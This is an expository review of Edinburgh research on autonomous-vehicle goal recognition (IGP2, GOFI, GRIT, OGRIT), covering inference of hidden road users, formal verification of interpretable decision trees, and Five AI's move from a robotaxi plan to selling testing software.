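In the roundabout scene, the ego vehicle is waiting to enter when another car moves from the inner lane to the outer one and slows down. Both actions make sense for a driver taking the south exit, so the observed path earns almost as much reward as the best path to that exit, but they would waste time for a driver going further round. The estimated probability that the car will take the south exit therefore rises, and in most simulations it leaves the roundabout without getting in the ego vehicle's way. The ego vehicle enters while the other car is still on the roundabout and finishes about two seconds sooner than it does with constant-speed predictions.

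IGP2 computes a number for most of these steps, and the released code keeps the results of the search. IGP2's *Overwriting MCTS* page explains that the tree stores what it sampled for the other cars and that each node keeps a record of its simulations. An engineer who wants to know why the ego vehicle entered could look up the following:

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the other car probably going? | The posterior of each exit |
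| Why that exit? | The rewards of the best plan and the observed path, for each exit |
| How will it get there? | Up to two predicted trajectories per exit, with their probabilities |
| What happened when the ego vehicle tried a move? | The simulated runs, with separate scores for time, jerk and so on |
| How did the moves compare? | The Q-value and number of tries for each macro action |

The timing of the entry is harder to find in the tree because IGP2 has no macro action for waiting at the line. The car enters a road as part of "exit left" or "exit right", and both include the "give way" manoeuvre, which ends early if IGP2 predicts that the ego vehicle can enter safely. The tree can therefore show the same macro action for a car that enters immediately and one that waits ten seconds.

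These numbers also do not show that the other car's goal affected when the ego vehicle entered. It might have entered at the same moment if the other car had been going somewhere else or had not been there. Testing this would require rerunning the planner with that car's goal changed or the car removed, an idea that the later work on automatic explanations takes up.

### How far the plans explain themselves

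Albrecht and colleagues say that they can extract intuitive explanations from IGP2, and their evidence is the caption to their figure of the four scenes, which gives a sensible reason for each decision. But they wrote the caption having also designed the system and the scenes, and they did not test whether anyone else could work out the reasons or understand them. The caption shows that an expert can derive a reason from IGP2's numbers, which is a much weaker result than showing that a car can generate explanations for a passenger.

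Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, accept this limitation. They describe IGP2 as transparent but say it "requires expert domain-knowledge" to interpret. They used the captions as the correct answers when testing their own explanation software. According to the caption for the lane-change scene, the ego vehicle changes lanes to avoid being slowed down, but when the researchers started the two cars close together, the simulations showed that staying in the lane could also end in a collision. They attribute the difference to the random starting positions, so the caption was not wrong about the original runs. However, a reason written once for a whole scene may not be the main reason in every run of it.

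*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the search trees as difficult to parse because they grow unevenly, rely on rules like UCB1, and get their values from large numbers of simulations. IGP2's trees are easier to read because it runs only 30 simulations over macro actions with recognisable names, and Gyevnar and colleagues report that the trees are usually no more than four levels deep. If developers ran thousands of simulations to catch rare dangers, the tree would become harder to inspect.

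### From simulated drivers to real roads

The experiments used rule-driven cars and a simulated manoeuvre detector, so they show how much goal recognition helps when drivers behave much as the model expects. They did not measure how often real drivers behave that way, and Brewitt and colleagues later found that IGP2 could not plan a route to some real drivers' goals.

Every simulated car also kept its distance automatically, so it would brake if the ego vehicle pulled in ahead of it. A real driver might be looking elsewhere and not brake, which matters because most of IGP2's time savings come from entering small gaps. The IGP2 code also doesn't support traffic signals, so it could not drive through most city centres as it stands.

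Planning once a second is slow for a real car, which at 36 km/h travels 10 metres between plans. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) require at least ten plans per second from their planner at the self-driving company Motional. They tested it on more than 500 miles of driving around Las Vegas and believe it is the first planner based on Monte Carlo tree search to drive on public roads. It runs 400 simulations per plan, and generating its candidate trajectories takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

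Motional's planner achieves this speed by solving a narrower problem. The search controls only how the car speeds up and slows down along its lane, and it uses only the likeliest predicted path of each other car, like the single-guess version of IGP2. Frequent replanning makes a wrong guess less harmful when the car is following traffic, because the car can still brake a tenth of a second later. It helps less at a roundabout, where the car may already be in another driver's path. The search tree also explains only part of the car's behaviour, because it produces up to 100 candidate trajectories and a neural network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving chooses between them.

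## When something hidden explains a driver's behaviour

IGP2's tree search can only simulate vehicles that the ego vehicle has seen. Hanna and colleagues illustrate the danger with a scene much like IGP2's merging scene. A car stops and leaves a gap ahead of it. The driver may be letting the ego vehicle in, or may have forgotten to indicate a right turn and be waiting for an oncoming car that a building hides from the ego vehicle. In the second case, the ego vehicle may hit the oncoming car if it takes the gap.

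One response is to assume the worst about every blind spot. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems that planned as if an infinitely long vehicle might emerge at maximum speed. This keeps the car safe from whatever is hidden but can cause deadlock in dense traffic. GOFI (Goal and Occluded Factor Inference), the 2021 extension of IGP2, instead uses the behaviour of visible drivers as evidence of what is hidden, since they can often see what the ego vehicle cannot.

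### Other drivers as sensors

The idea of inferring hidden objects from other drivers' behaviour is older than GOFI. In *People as Sensors* (2017), Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues had five people drive towards a crosswalk in a simulator, 1,440 times in all. In half the runs, a pedestrian appeared from behind an obstacle. The researchers sorted the drivers' speed and braking into ten typical patterns and measured how often each pattern occurred when a given patch of road ahead was occupied. A car behind could then use Bayes' rule to estimate from the leading driver's behaviour whether someone was crossing out of sight.

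The same behaviour can have several hidden explanations, though. In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021), Itkina, Mun and colleagues point out that a driver moving at a constant speed could be in flowing traffic or on an empty road. Their neural network therefore produces several possible maps of the space ahead of each driver and gives each map a probability.

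Hanna and colleagues object that earlier work by Afolabi and colleagues and by Sun, Zhan and colleagues ignores where the driver is going. In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019), Sun, Zhan and colleagues inferred hidden objects using a model of what drivers try to optimise. A driver who slows down before a junction may have seen a pedestrian or may be about to turn. Without some estimate of the driver's goal, it is hard to tell how much the braking reveals about the road ahead.

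### Why the goal and the hidden cause need a joint estimate

A driver's goal and a hidden object have to be inferred together. Running IGP2 to find the goal and a people-as-sensors method to find the object, then combining the answers, fails because the two questions become linked once the ego vehicle has seen the driver's behaviour. Beforehand, whether a driver wants to turn has nothing to do with whether a car is coming round the corner. But once the driver stops, an oncoming car would make turning a much better explanation of the stop, and if the driver is turning, an oncoming car becomes more likely.

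GOFI therefore calculates a probability for every combination of a goal g and a hidden situation z, such as "an oncoming car behind the building" or "nothing there":

Pr(g, z | trajectory) ∝ L(trajectory | g, z) × p(g) × p(z)

The goal and the hidden situation are independent beforehand, so each has its own prior. As in IGP2, the likelihood L compares the driver's path with the best plan, but GOFI works out that plan as if z were true. If an oncoming car is in the way, the best plan for a right turn includes a wait, so waiting doesn't lower L for that goal.

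As an invented example, suppose a driver has stopped and is equally likely beforehand to be turning or going straight on, and that the prior probability of a hidden oncoming car is 0.1. The likelihood of stopping is 1.0 for a driver who is turning with a hidden car in the way and 0.1 for one who is turning with no hidden car. For a driver going straight on, it is 0.05 either way, since they have little reason to stop except perhaps to let the ego vehicle in. Multiplying and rescaling gives these probabilities:

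| | Hidden car | No hidden car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Straight on | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The entries are rounded. The stop raises the probability of a hidden car from 0.10 to 0.44. If the ego vehicle learned that the driver was turning, the probability would rise further, to 0.53, and if it learned that the driver was going straight on, it would fall back to 0.10.

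Multiplying the two totals would give 0.35 for a turn with a hidden car, instead of the correct 0.42. It would also give 0.09 for going straight on with a hidden car, more than four times the correct figure. A planner using these products would run too many simulations of a combination that rarely happens.

Plain goal recognition, which uses only the "no hidden car" column, gives the turn a probability of 0.67. That estimate is fairly close in this example. The larger problem is that none of the planner's simulations would include an oncoming car.

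The result depends heavily on the prior probability of a hidden car. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the stop would raise that probability only to about 0.07. Hanna and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments but did not estimate this value from traffic data. They explain that a higher value could make the ego vehicle too cautious.

Inferring a hidden vehicle can also let the ego vehicle drive less cautiously. In a scene that Gyevnár and colleagues later used to test AXIS, a car on the main road stops for a long time, showing no sign of turning, and nothing comes the other way. The best explanation is that a vehicle behind a building is blocking the car's path, so the ego vehicle can use the gap.

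### From joint probabilities to a plan

GOFI passes these probabilities to the same kind of tree search that IGP2 uses. Each simulation first draws a hidden situation and then draws each visible car's goal from the probabilities for that situation, so the goals still depend on what is hidden. In the example, about 44 of every 100 simulations would include the oncoming car. In the simulations, a hidden vehicle drives along its lane at constant speed, and a hidden obstacle stays where it is.

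When several drivers are visible, GOFI can combine the evidence from their behaviour by using the result from one as the prior for the next. If a second driver stopped in the same way as the first, the probability of a hidden car would rise from 0.44 to about 0.84. This is reasonable if both drivers have seen the oncoming car. If the second driver slowed down only because the first did, GOFI could count the same evidence twice.

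GOFI's main drawback is planning time. It needs two plans for every combination of goal and hidden situation, or 2|G||Z| plans for each visible car, where |G| is the number of goals and |Z| the number of hidden situations. Each possible hiding place can be occupied or empty, so every extra place doubles |Z|. GOFI needs eight plans for two goals and one hiding place, and 192 for three goals and five hiding places. Hanna and colleagues note that a computer could run the plans in parallel, in principle taking little longer than the slowest one. A car in dense traffic would still need many processors to do this.

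### Four scenes with something hidden

Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenes, each with one hidden object and one visible car that had two possible goals.

| Scene | What the visible car does | What the ego vehicle cannot see | What it might hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slows down before a junction | A pedestrian crossing the road | The pedestrian |
| 2 | Changes lanes, then changes back | A stopped vehicle in the first lane | The stopped vehicle |
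| 3 | Stops and waits | An oncoming vehicle behind a building | The oncoming vehicle |
| 4 | Slows down as it approaches a junction | A stopped car around the corner | The visible car |

The researchers compared GOFI with plain goal recognition, which represents IGP2, and with two oracles that had information no real car would have. One oracle was given the presence of the hidden object and inferred only the goal, while the other was given the goal and inferred only the hidden object. The oracles show how much anyone could learn from the visible car's behaviour. The researchers averaged the inferred probabilities over 20 repetitions with varied starting positions and speeds.

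GOFI's probability for the hidden object rose in every scene as it observed more of the visible car's behaviour, and in some scenes it came close to that of the oracle that was given the goal. Plain goal recognition gave the true goal a lower probability than any other method did. In scene 4 it settled on the wrong goal because the visible car had slowed for the stopped car around the corner, and it could only explain the braking as preparation for a turn. An ego vehicle that relies on this prediction may pull out in front of a car that is not going to turn. GOFI never settled on a wrong goal, but it did not always give the right one a high probability. In some scenes, the goal was hard to infer even for the oracle that was given the hidden object.

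In the first set of driving tests, the ego vehicle could never see the hidden object, even at close range. In all four scenes, GOFI completed more runs without a collision than plain goal recognition. It also did better than a version of GOFI that planned only for the most probable hidden situation and goal.

An ego vehicle that never sees the hidden object is artificial, so the researchers repeated scenes 1 to 3 with one that could eventually see it. Plain goal recognition and the single-guess version both had fewer collisions than before, and GOFI had none. The single-guess version crashed only in some runs of scene 2.

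These later tests are the better guide to how much GOFI would help a real car, because they measure the value of an early warning to a car with working sensors. Some of that value comes from the slow planner, though. Hanna and colleagues partly blame its rate of one plan per second for the other methods' remaining collisions, and a faster planner would probably avoid some of them without inferring hidden objects. GOFI's collision-free record may also rest on few runs. If the driving tests used 20 runs per scene, as the inference tests did, no collisions in 20 runs would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

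### When nothing is there

All four scenes contain a hidden object, which favours a method that looks for one. Hanna and colleagues therefore changed scenes 2 and 4 by removing the object and giving the visible car its other goal. Plain goal recognition then performed best. GOFI did worse than that but better than the oracle, which wrongly assumed that the object was still there. In scene 2, GOFI at first took the lane change as a sign of a stopped vehicle, but the probability it gave to that vehicle fell back to 0.1 as the car stayed in its new lane and then turned.

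The temporary suspicion is acceptable if it only makes the ego vehicle hesitate for a moment. But these extra tests covered only the inferences, not how much time the ego vehicle would lose.

The probability returned to 0.1 rather than to zero because the turn explained the car's behaviour equally well with or without a hidden object. Other behaviour can lower the probability of a hidden object. If a driver goes through a crossing at full speed, and this would be ten times less likely with a pedestrian on it, the probability of a pedestrian falls from 0.1 to about 0.01. This inference is risky because GOFI assumes that the visible driver knows about the hidden object. A driver who has failed to notice the pedestrian would also go through at full speed, and the ego vehicle would then underestimate the danger.

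GOFI also needs someone to specify where objects might be hidden. Hanna and colleagues suggest finding blind spots from the car's sensors and a map, but they leave this to future work, along with deciding how an object in each blind spot might behave. They did not test a scene with two hidden objects, or one with two visible drivers whose behaviour suggests different conclusions about what is hidden.

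### Learning about hidden traffic from recordings

A later system, BiVO, learns where hidden road users tend to be and how they move. Christianos, Karkus and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models*. Christianos, from Edinburgh, did the work as an intern at the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Albrecht was a co-author. BiVO first uses a network based on one by Itkina and colleagues to map which hidden areas are probably occupied. A second network then generates paths that road users might take out of those areas. The planner samples up to 1,000 of these paths and avoids routes that cross many of them. The networks run in a few milliseconds.

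Christianos and colleagues tested BiVO on nuScenes, a collection of recorded real traffic. In 98% of the test scenes, a planner that knew about all the recorded hidden road users chose the same path as one that ignored them. This suggests that the situations GOFI addresses are uncommon, although they may be more common than this result implies, because the data omits road users that the recording car never detected.

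In the remaining, critical scenes, the paths chosen with BiVO had an average cost about 2% lower than those of the planner that ignored hidden road users. The cost combined collision risk with factors such as comfort and progress. Over all scenes, BiVO's cost was about 9% higher, because it made the car allow for road users who were not there. GOFI's false inferences in the altered scenes are a version of the same problem. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how heavily the cost function penalises a collision, and the average cost is a poor guide to how many crashes BiVO would prevent.

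BiVO doesn't need a list of hiding places, but it doesn't explicitly estimate where the visible driver is going. It also can't produce a table like the one above, which shows an engineer that the probability of a hidden car comes almost entirely from the case where the driver is turning. Rothenhäusler and colleagues add that BiVO handles each visible driver separately and covers only a fixed area around each one. Newer networks process the whole scene at once, but one of the leading ones tends to predict the same hidden road user several times. Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed their own system to prevent this.

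Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, argue that learned methods still struggle to predict the exact paths of hidden road users. Their system predicts how risky each stretch of lane is and slows the car where the risk is high. On recorded traffic from Waymo, it gave the car a longer time to collision than an existing method did. Its risk predictor uses only the map and the area visible to the car, so it doesn't take into account that a driver ahead has just braked.

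## Decision trees that can be read and formally checked

IGP2 and GOFI both plan routes for other drivers while the self-driving car is moving. If ten cars are visible and each has three possible goals, IGP2 runs 30 searches every time it updates its estimates, and smooths the speeds after each search. GRIT (Goal Recognition with Interpretable Trees), which Brewitt and colleagues presented in 2021, does the heavy computation before the car sets off. It learns from recorded traffic how cars heading for a given exit tend to behave, and on the road it only runs a short series of tests.

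The planning also makes IGP2 impractical to verify, since a proof would have to cover every route the search could take and every result the smoothing could produce. Testing is a poor substitute because, according to Brewitt and colleagues, it would take billions of miles of driving to demonstrate that a self-driving car is safe. A decision tree has a small number of possible outputs, all fixed in advance, so a computer can check every one.

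### From recorded traffic to a likelihood

GRIT uses Bayes' rule, as IGP2 does. Its priors come from how often cars in the recordings took each exit, and its likelihoods come from the trees. For each goal, a tree takes eight inputs describing the car's current situation: the length of the path to the goal, whether the car is in the correct lane for it, the car's speed, acceleration and angle in the lane, the distance and speed of the vehicle in front, and the distance of any oncoming vehicle.

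The recordings are drone videos of a T-junction, two crossroads and a roundabout in Germany. Brewitt and colleagues trained 47 trees, one for each combination of an exit and a way of reaching it, such as going straight on or turning left. A single tree per exit would have had to cover both cars that only need to continue along the road and cars that need to cross several lanes of traffic, and would have been harder to read.

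The training algorithm starts with all recorded samples for a goal and picks the test that best separates the cars that went there from those that didn't. It then repeats this within each branch. The researchers allowed at most seven tests in a row and cut back branches that added little.

In the "straight on" tree for the T-junction, the leaf (end point) for a car in the correct lane but angled more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the left has the likelihood calculated earlier, 0.5 × 1.97 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The starting value of 0.5 favours neither side, and the weights come from counting samples. At each point in the tree, the likelihood is

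L = w₁n₁ / (w₁n₁ + w₀n₀)

where n₁ is the number of samples at that point whose cars went to the goal and n₀ is the number whose cars went elsewhere. The factors w₁ and w₀ make the two groups count equally overall, however rare the goal is. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 training samples show cars going straight on. If 10 of those 200 reach this leaf, along with 98 of the other 800, then w₁ is 5, w₀ is 1.25 and the likelihood is 50 / (50 + 122.5), or 0.29. The low value means that cars going straight on were less than half as likely as other cars to be in this state (5% against 12%).

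This number compares one goal with all the others, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability of the observed driving given the goal. With two possible goals, both give the same posterior if the two trees divide up the cases in the same way. With three or more, GRIT's posteriors are approximate. Training also adds a small amount to every count, so no leaf has a likelihood of exactly zero. GRIT therefore never rules out a goal on its list, unlike IGP2, which rules out a goal when its planner finds no route to it.

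### Turning a tree into logic

To check a property, Brewitt and colleagues first translate the trees into logical statements. Each point in a tree becomes a statement that is true if the car reaches that point. For the leaf above, the car reaches the second test if it is in the correct lane, and it reaches the leaf if it is also angled far enough to the left. If it reaches the leaf, the likelihood is 0.291. They add Bayes' rule and a requirement that facts such as the car's speed be the same in every goal's tree.

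They then add the opposite of the property they want to prove and run an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic statements true together. In an example from *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026), the statements are x₁ + x₂ > 10 and x₁ < 0, and the solver might answer x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 12. When the statements include the opposite of a property, any answer is a counterexample to that property. If the solver establishes that there is no answer, the property holds for every possible input.

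Formally checking GRIT took an average of 65.2 milliseconds per tree. A tree with seven levels of tests has at most 128 leaves, so a property that compares two goals involves at most 16,384 pairs of leaves, and many of those pairs contradict each other. Larger models take much longer to check. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) measured a different kind of check on models that combine many trees. Those checks took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Developers can wait for the results because the checks run before the car drives, but they would have to repeat the checks every time the trees changed.

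### A counterexample at the T-junction

At the T-junction, GRIT always ranks "turn left" first for a car in the left-turn lane, but the matching claim about the straight-on lane failed because of this counterexample:

| | Straight on | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Path to goal | 78.09 m | 57.09 m |
| In correct lane | Yes | No |
| Speed | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | −1 | −1 |
| Angle in lane | 0.031 radians | 0.031 radians |
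| Vehicle in front | 32.87 m away, stationary | 32.87 m away, stationary |
| Likelihood | 0.049 | 0.924 |
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Taken literally, a car with a speed of zero and an acceleration of −1 is about to roll backwards. A car braking to a halt comes close to this state just before its deceleration ends, and smoothed measurements might show it for a few video frames, but a car driving normally would not stay in it. Brewitt and colleagues describe the car as going slowly and decelerating, which is much more common. GRIT may well treat the two cases alike, because its trees only test whether a value is above or below a threshold. The solver's zero therefore represents a whole range of low speeds.

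The solver may also have combined path lengths that don't occur together at this junction. A real car's position determines its distance to both exits, but the researchers' description of the encoding mentions no such link. Impossible inputs don't invalidate a proof, because a property that holds for all inputs also holds for the possible ones. But they make a counterexample less informative, because someone has to work out whether it could happen. Developers could avoid some of this work by adding basic physical rules to the statements, such as that a stationary car cannot be decelerating.

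Brewitt and colleagues then proved a weaker property, that a car in the straight-on lane always has a probability above 0.2 of going straight on. The counterexample, at 0.2014, is almost the worst case. This guarantee depends heavily on the priors. The figures in the table imply that the prior for going straight on was nearly five times the prior for turning left. With equal priors, the same likelihoods would give only 0.05. If a developer changed the priors to suit evening traffic, the proof would no longer apply.

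GRIT's predictions were also expected to become more certain as a car got closer to its goal at this junction. The solver found that this property did not always hold either, but in this case the mistake was in the property, not in the trees. A car may look from a distance as if it is going to turn left and then carry on without changing lanes, and GRIT's predictions should become less certain at that point.

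### Two properties across all 47 trees

The researchers also checked two properties on every tree. The first was that, all else being equal, being in the correct lane for a goal never makes that goal less likely. It held for 43 of the 47 trees. In one of the four failures, a car was in the wrong lane for a turn but moving slowly. Brewitt and colleagues consider GRIT's output reasonable because the driver may have slowed down to turn. But the property compares two cars going at the same speed, so a low speed explains why the turn is likely for both cars, but not why it is more likely for the one in the wrong lane. More probably, the tree learned from too few slow cars in one of the lanes.

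The second property concerns the inference in Brewitt's junction example, where a driver stops because an oncoming car blocks their turn. If a car has stopped with no stationary vehicle ahead of it, an oncoming vehicle should never make a goal on the far side of the oncoming lane less likely. This held for 44 of the 47 trees. The solver checked a narrower version of the property. It compared an oncoming vehicle at 20 metres with one at 100 metres, which appears to stand for a clear road, so the check doesn't cover a vehicle at 50 metres.

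Both properties also allow the likelihood to stay the same. A tree that contains no test for oncoming vehicles automatically passes the second property, because its output is the same with or without them. The 44 successes therefore show that those trees don't get the relationship backwards, but some of them may not have learned it.

Brewitt and colleagues used the failures to understand the trees but did not try to correct them. A developer could enforce the lane property during training, since common tree-building software can keep the output from falling as a given feature increases. Kumar tried this on models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, alternating between checking the models and constraining them. The original model was 82.5% accurate and broke all four of Kumar's rules. A model with constraints on every feature satisfied three but was only 67.2%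 accurate. None of the 33 versions satisfied all four rules with an accuracy above 80%. GRIT might lose much less accuracy, because most of its trees already have the lane property. The oncoming-vehicle property would be harder to enforce this way, because it applies only to stopped cars and a constraint would affect moving ones too.

### New roads and blocked views

GRIT's trees work only at the junctions where the researchers trained them, and they need information about every nearby vehicle. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues, 2023) addresses both limits with OGRIT (Goal Recognition with Interpretable Trees under Occlusion).

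OGRIT has one tree for each type of goal, such as "exit left" or "enter right", where "exit" means leaving a road with priority and "enter" means joining one. At an unfamiliar junction, OGRIT finds the reachable exits on a detailed map, assigns each one a type and uses the tree for that type. The trees' inputs must make sense at any junction, so OGRIT adds features such as the angle between the car's heading and the goal.

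To handle blocked views, OGRIT draws lines from the ego vehicle past the edges of each building or vehicle and marks the area behind as hidden. It also treats everything more than 100 metres away as hidden. It then records which facts it cannot establish. For example, if a building hides the oncoming lane, the indicator "oncoming vehicle missing" is true. Without this indicator, a tree could not distinguish an empty lane from a hidden one. OGRIT's trees may test an oncoming vehicle's speed only in a branch where an earlier test has shown that the oncoming lane is visible.

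That rule causes a problem in training. The usual algorithm picks the single test that is most useful immediately, but whether the ego vehicle can see a lane often gives no information about where another driver is going. The algorithm would then never add the visibility test or the useful test that has to follow it. For example, suppose that 100 of 200 stopped cars are turning right, and that the oncoming lane is visible for 100 of the 200, including 50 that are turning right. Splitting the cars by visibility leaves both groups evenly divided. But if every right-turning car in the visible group is waiting for an oncoming vehicle and none of the others is, a second test for such waiting separates that group perfectly. OGRIT's training looks one step ahead and scores the two tests as a pair, with a small penalty for the extra complexity.

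Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues found the resulting trees easy to interpret. In their example, a car on a roundabout has a likelihood of only 0.0003 of taking a certain exit. The tree reaches this figure because the path to the exit is shorter than 84.73 metres (weight 1.32), the car is angled more than 0.61 radians to the right (0.05) and the path is longer than 35.05 metres (0.01). In other words, the car has turned sharply right well before the exit. A person can follow the calculation but could not explain why the threshold is 35.05 metres and not 30, because the exact distances are simply where the training data divided best.

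The researchers used the solver to check three properties of OGRIT. They proved that, at a junction where a car can go straight on or exit left, hiding the oncoming lane never makes OGRIT's prediction of the car's goal more certain. For the roundabout, they proved that OGRIT rates a goal with an unknown exit number at least as likely as it would if that exit were known to lead back to the road the driver came in on. Drivers rarely leave by that road. The roundabout proof covers only cars exactly 50 metres from the exit and pointing straight along their lane.

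The property that failed is related to GOFI's reasoning about hidden vehicles. If a car has stopped at a junction, "enter right" should be more probable when the oncoming lane is hidden than when the ego vehicle can see that it is empty, because a hidden vehicle could explain the stop. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, probably by mistake.) In the solver's counterexample, another car had stopped 8.5 metres ahead. The researchers point out that the driver then has a reason to stop even if nothing is coming. This explains why seeing an empty lane should no longer make "enter right" less probable, but not why it should make it more probable.

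### Accuracy on recorded traffic

The most accurate method overall in both papers was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent neural network designed to retain information over many steps. In the GRIT experiments, the LSTM and GRIT were about equally accurate at the T-junction and the marked crossroads, and the LSTM was slightly better at the unmarked crossroads and the roundabout. The LSTM used only the car's own movements, whereas GRIT also used information about the lanes and other vehicles. Another neural method, which generated 100 possible paths and counted how many ended near each goal, did much worse than GRIT until the car had almost reached its goal.

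The researchers discarded any car that did not reach one of the listed goals, so these comparisons exclude some of the hardest cases. For example, a driver who pulled into an unlisted driveway would not have counted against any method.

OGRIT's experiments used GRIT's original four locations and seven roundabouts from a third set of drone videos. The drones filmed everything from above, so the researchers calculated what each driver could have seen, treating every car in turn as the ego vehicle. They released the results as three datasets, inDO, rounDO and OpenDDO, which other researchers can use to test prediction when views are blocked. The calculation is two-dimensional, so it doesn't account for a driver seeing over a low car.

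At all four original locations, OGRIT gave the true goal a higher probability than GRIT did, and it came close to a version of OGRIT that had all the hidden information. The comparison with GRIT is somewhat unfair, because GRIT can't handle missing data and the researchers therefore removed every feature that could be missing, including the car's speed. OGRIT also did better than IGP2 everywhere except the T-junction. One likely reason is that IGP2 uses only what a car does after it is first seen, so it doesn't take into account that the car was already in a turning lane when it came into view.

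The researchers then trained OGRIT on the seven new roundabouts and tested it on the German roundabout in the original set. It clearly beat IGP2 again, but the LSTM was more accurate than OGRIT, especially once cars had completed more than 60% of their journey to the exit. One of the main reasons for preferring the Edinburgh approach is that neural networks may fail in unfamiliar conditions, but here the network handled an unfamiliar road better than the tree did. The test was mild, since both the training and the test data came from drone videos of roundabouts, and it provides little evidence of how either method would handle snow or a closed lane.

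For this test, OGRIT's trees used a single feature, the angle to the goal, which the researchers chose because it generalised well. That angle is never missing for a visible car, so these trees did not need the indicators for hidden data. The evidence that OGRIT works on new roads therefore comes from different trees than the evidence that it handles blocked views.

The trees also have no speed advantage over the LSTM, which was the fastest method in the GRIT paper. GRIT takes 4.9 milliseconds per estimate and OGRIT takes 26, mainly because OGRIT has to work out which areas are hidden. Both are fast enough for driving and much faster than IGP2.

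More recent results suggest that tree-based methods don't have to be less accurate than an LSTM. In *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) predicted lane changes on German motorways with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many trees. Around slip roads, it was 96% accurate one second ahead, compared with 87% for a two-layer LSTM. Three seconds ahead, the figures were 81% and 71%. The test data came from different sites than the training data, which is some evidence that trees can work on new roads. But the model uses about 100 features, and a person couldn't follow its calculation by hand, as they can with GRIT. Shi and colleagues forced some relationships to run in the right direction during training, but did not formally verify the trained model.

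Another option is to have a language model write the predictor. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used one to write and repeatedly improve short programs that predict people's paths. On a dataset not used in this process, the programs beat deep learning methods. A later version of *TrajEvo* describes their logic as "transparent and verifiable". An engineer can read such a program, but proving that a property holds for every input could be much harder than for a tree, depending on what the language model wrote.

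### What the proofs leave open

The solver proves how the trees behave, not that their predictions are true. The proved property guarantees that if a driver in the left-turn lane at the T-junction intends to go straight on, GRIT will rank the wrong goal first for as long as the car stays in that lane and both exits remain possible. In the straight-on lane, where the matching property failed, GRIT can change its ranking when other evidence points to a left turn. A proved property is therefore not always desirable, although a planner that considers every goal would still allow for the less likely one.

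The proofs also start from the features, so they assume that the car's sensors and map are correct. If the ego vehicle misjudges which lane another car is in, GRIT will apply its rules to incorrect information. As with IGP2, GRIT can identify a driver's real goal only if that goal is on its list of possible goals. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues note that OGRIT accounts for blocked views only from the ego vehicle's position. Another driver may slow down because their own view is blocked, and OGRIT can't represent that.

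Brewitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this kind of verification was not possible with deep learning models. Researchers can now prove some much more limited properties of recurrent networks. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, prove that small changes to one input cannot change a network's answer. Their method calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output. The bounds become looser at every time step, so on their own they often fail to certify a safe input. Splitting the calculation into cases tightens them, but the number of cases grows exponentially. Lin and Hong therefore split only the parts of the network that matter most, which certified more inputs than the bounds alone. They tested simple recurrent networks that classify images and pen strokes, not LSTMs that predict traffic. Even if the method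 worked for an LSTM like Brewitt's, it would cover slight variations on one recorded car and could not establish a rule for every car in a lane.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, offer a guarantee that does involve the truth of a prediction. They take a recording of a pedestrian, add random noise to the positions 10,000 times and count how often the prediction stays within 2 metres of where the pedestrian really went, on average along the path. From this count they calculate a radius:

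R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the size of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of how often the prediction was close enough, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If σ is 0.4 metres and p is 0.98, the radius is about 0.82 metres. If the combined error in the recorded positions is smaller than the radius, the prediction will still be close enough more than half the time when the noise is added. The chance that the calculation has overstated the radius is at most one in a thousand. In the main experiments, the network made 20 predictions each time, and only the best one had to be close enough. The calculation requires the pedestrian's actual path, so it can certify a prediction only after the pedestrian has walked that path.

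## Five AI, Bosch and the British self-driving industry

Five AI was changing its business while its staff worked with the Edinburgh researchers on these methods. It had planned to run driverless cars in London, but turned to selling tools that other companies use to develop and test their driving software.

### From a driverless fleet to testing software

Five AI began in 2015 according to Verdict, or in 2016 according to Bosch, the German car-parts and technology company that now owns it. Five AI's co-founder and chief executive was Stan Boland, a technology entrepreneur who had already co-founded two other companies. In 2017, according to Sifted, the company planned to offer customers a fleet of shared self-driving vehicles. It raised £26.8 million that year, as Computing's *FiveAI driverless car trials begin today on roads in London* reports, including £12.8 million through a project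 called StreetWise.

The company started by collecting data. Croydon Council told residents in *FiveAI vehicles begin data gathering in Croydon to prepare for autonomous driving* (2018) that trained drivers would drive up to ten cars normally around Croydon and Bromley for ten months. Passenger trials followed in autumn 2019. ITS International's *FiveAI starts AV commuter trials in London* (2019) lists the insurer Direct Line and the Transport Research Laboratory as partners. The self-driving route was 19 kilometres long, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the trial would last two months and collect feedback from participants.

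In March 2020, Five AI raised another US$41 million (Evans, 2020, *Five to tackle AV challenges with US$41m in funding*). Boland told Sifted that the company would now work on some of the hardest problems in self-driving and license the results to bigger companies. Five AI kept a prototype driving system, but Boland told PhocusWire that its purpose was now to help develop a cloud service for customers.

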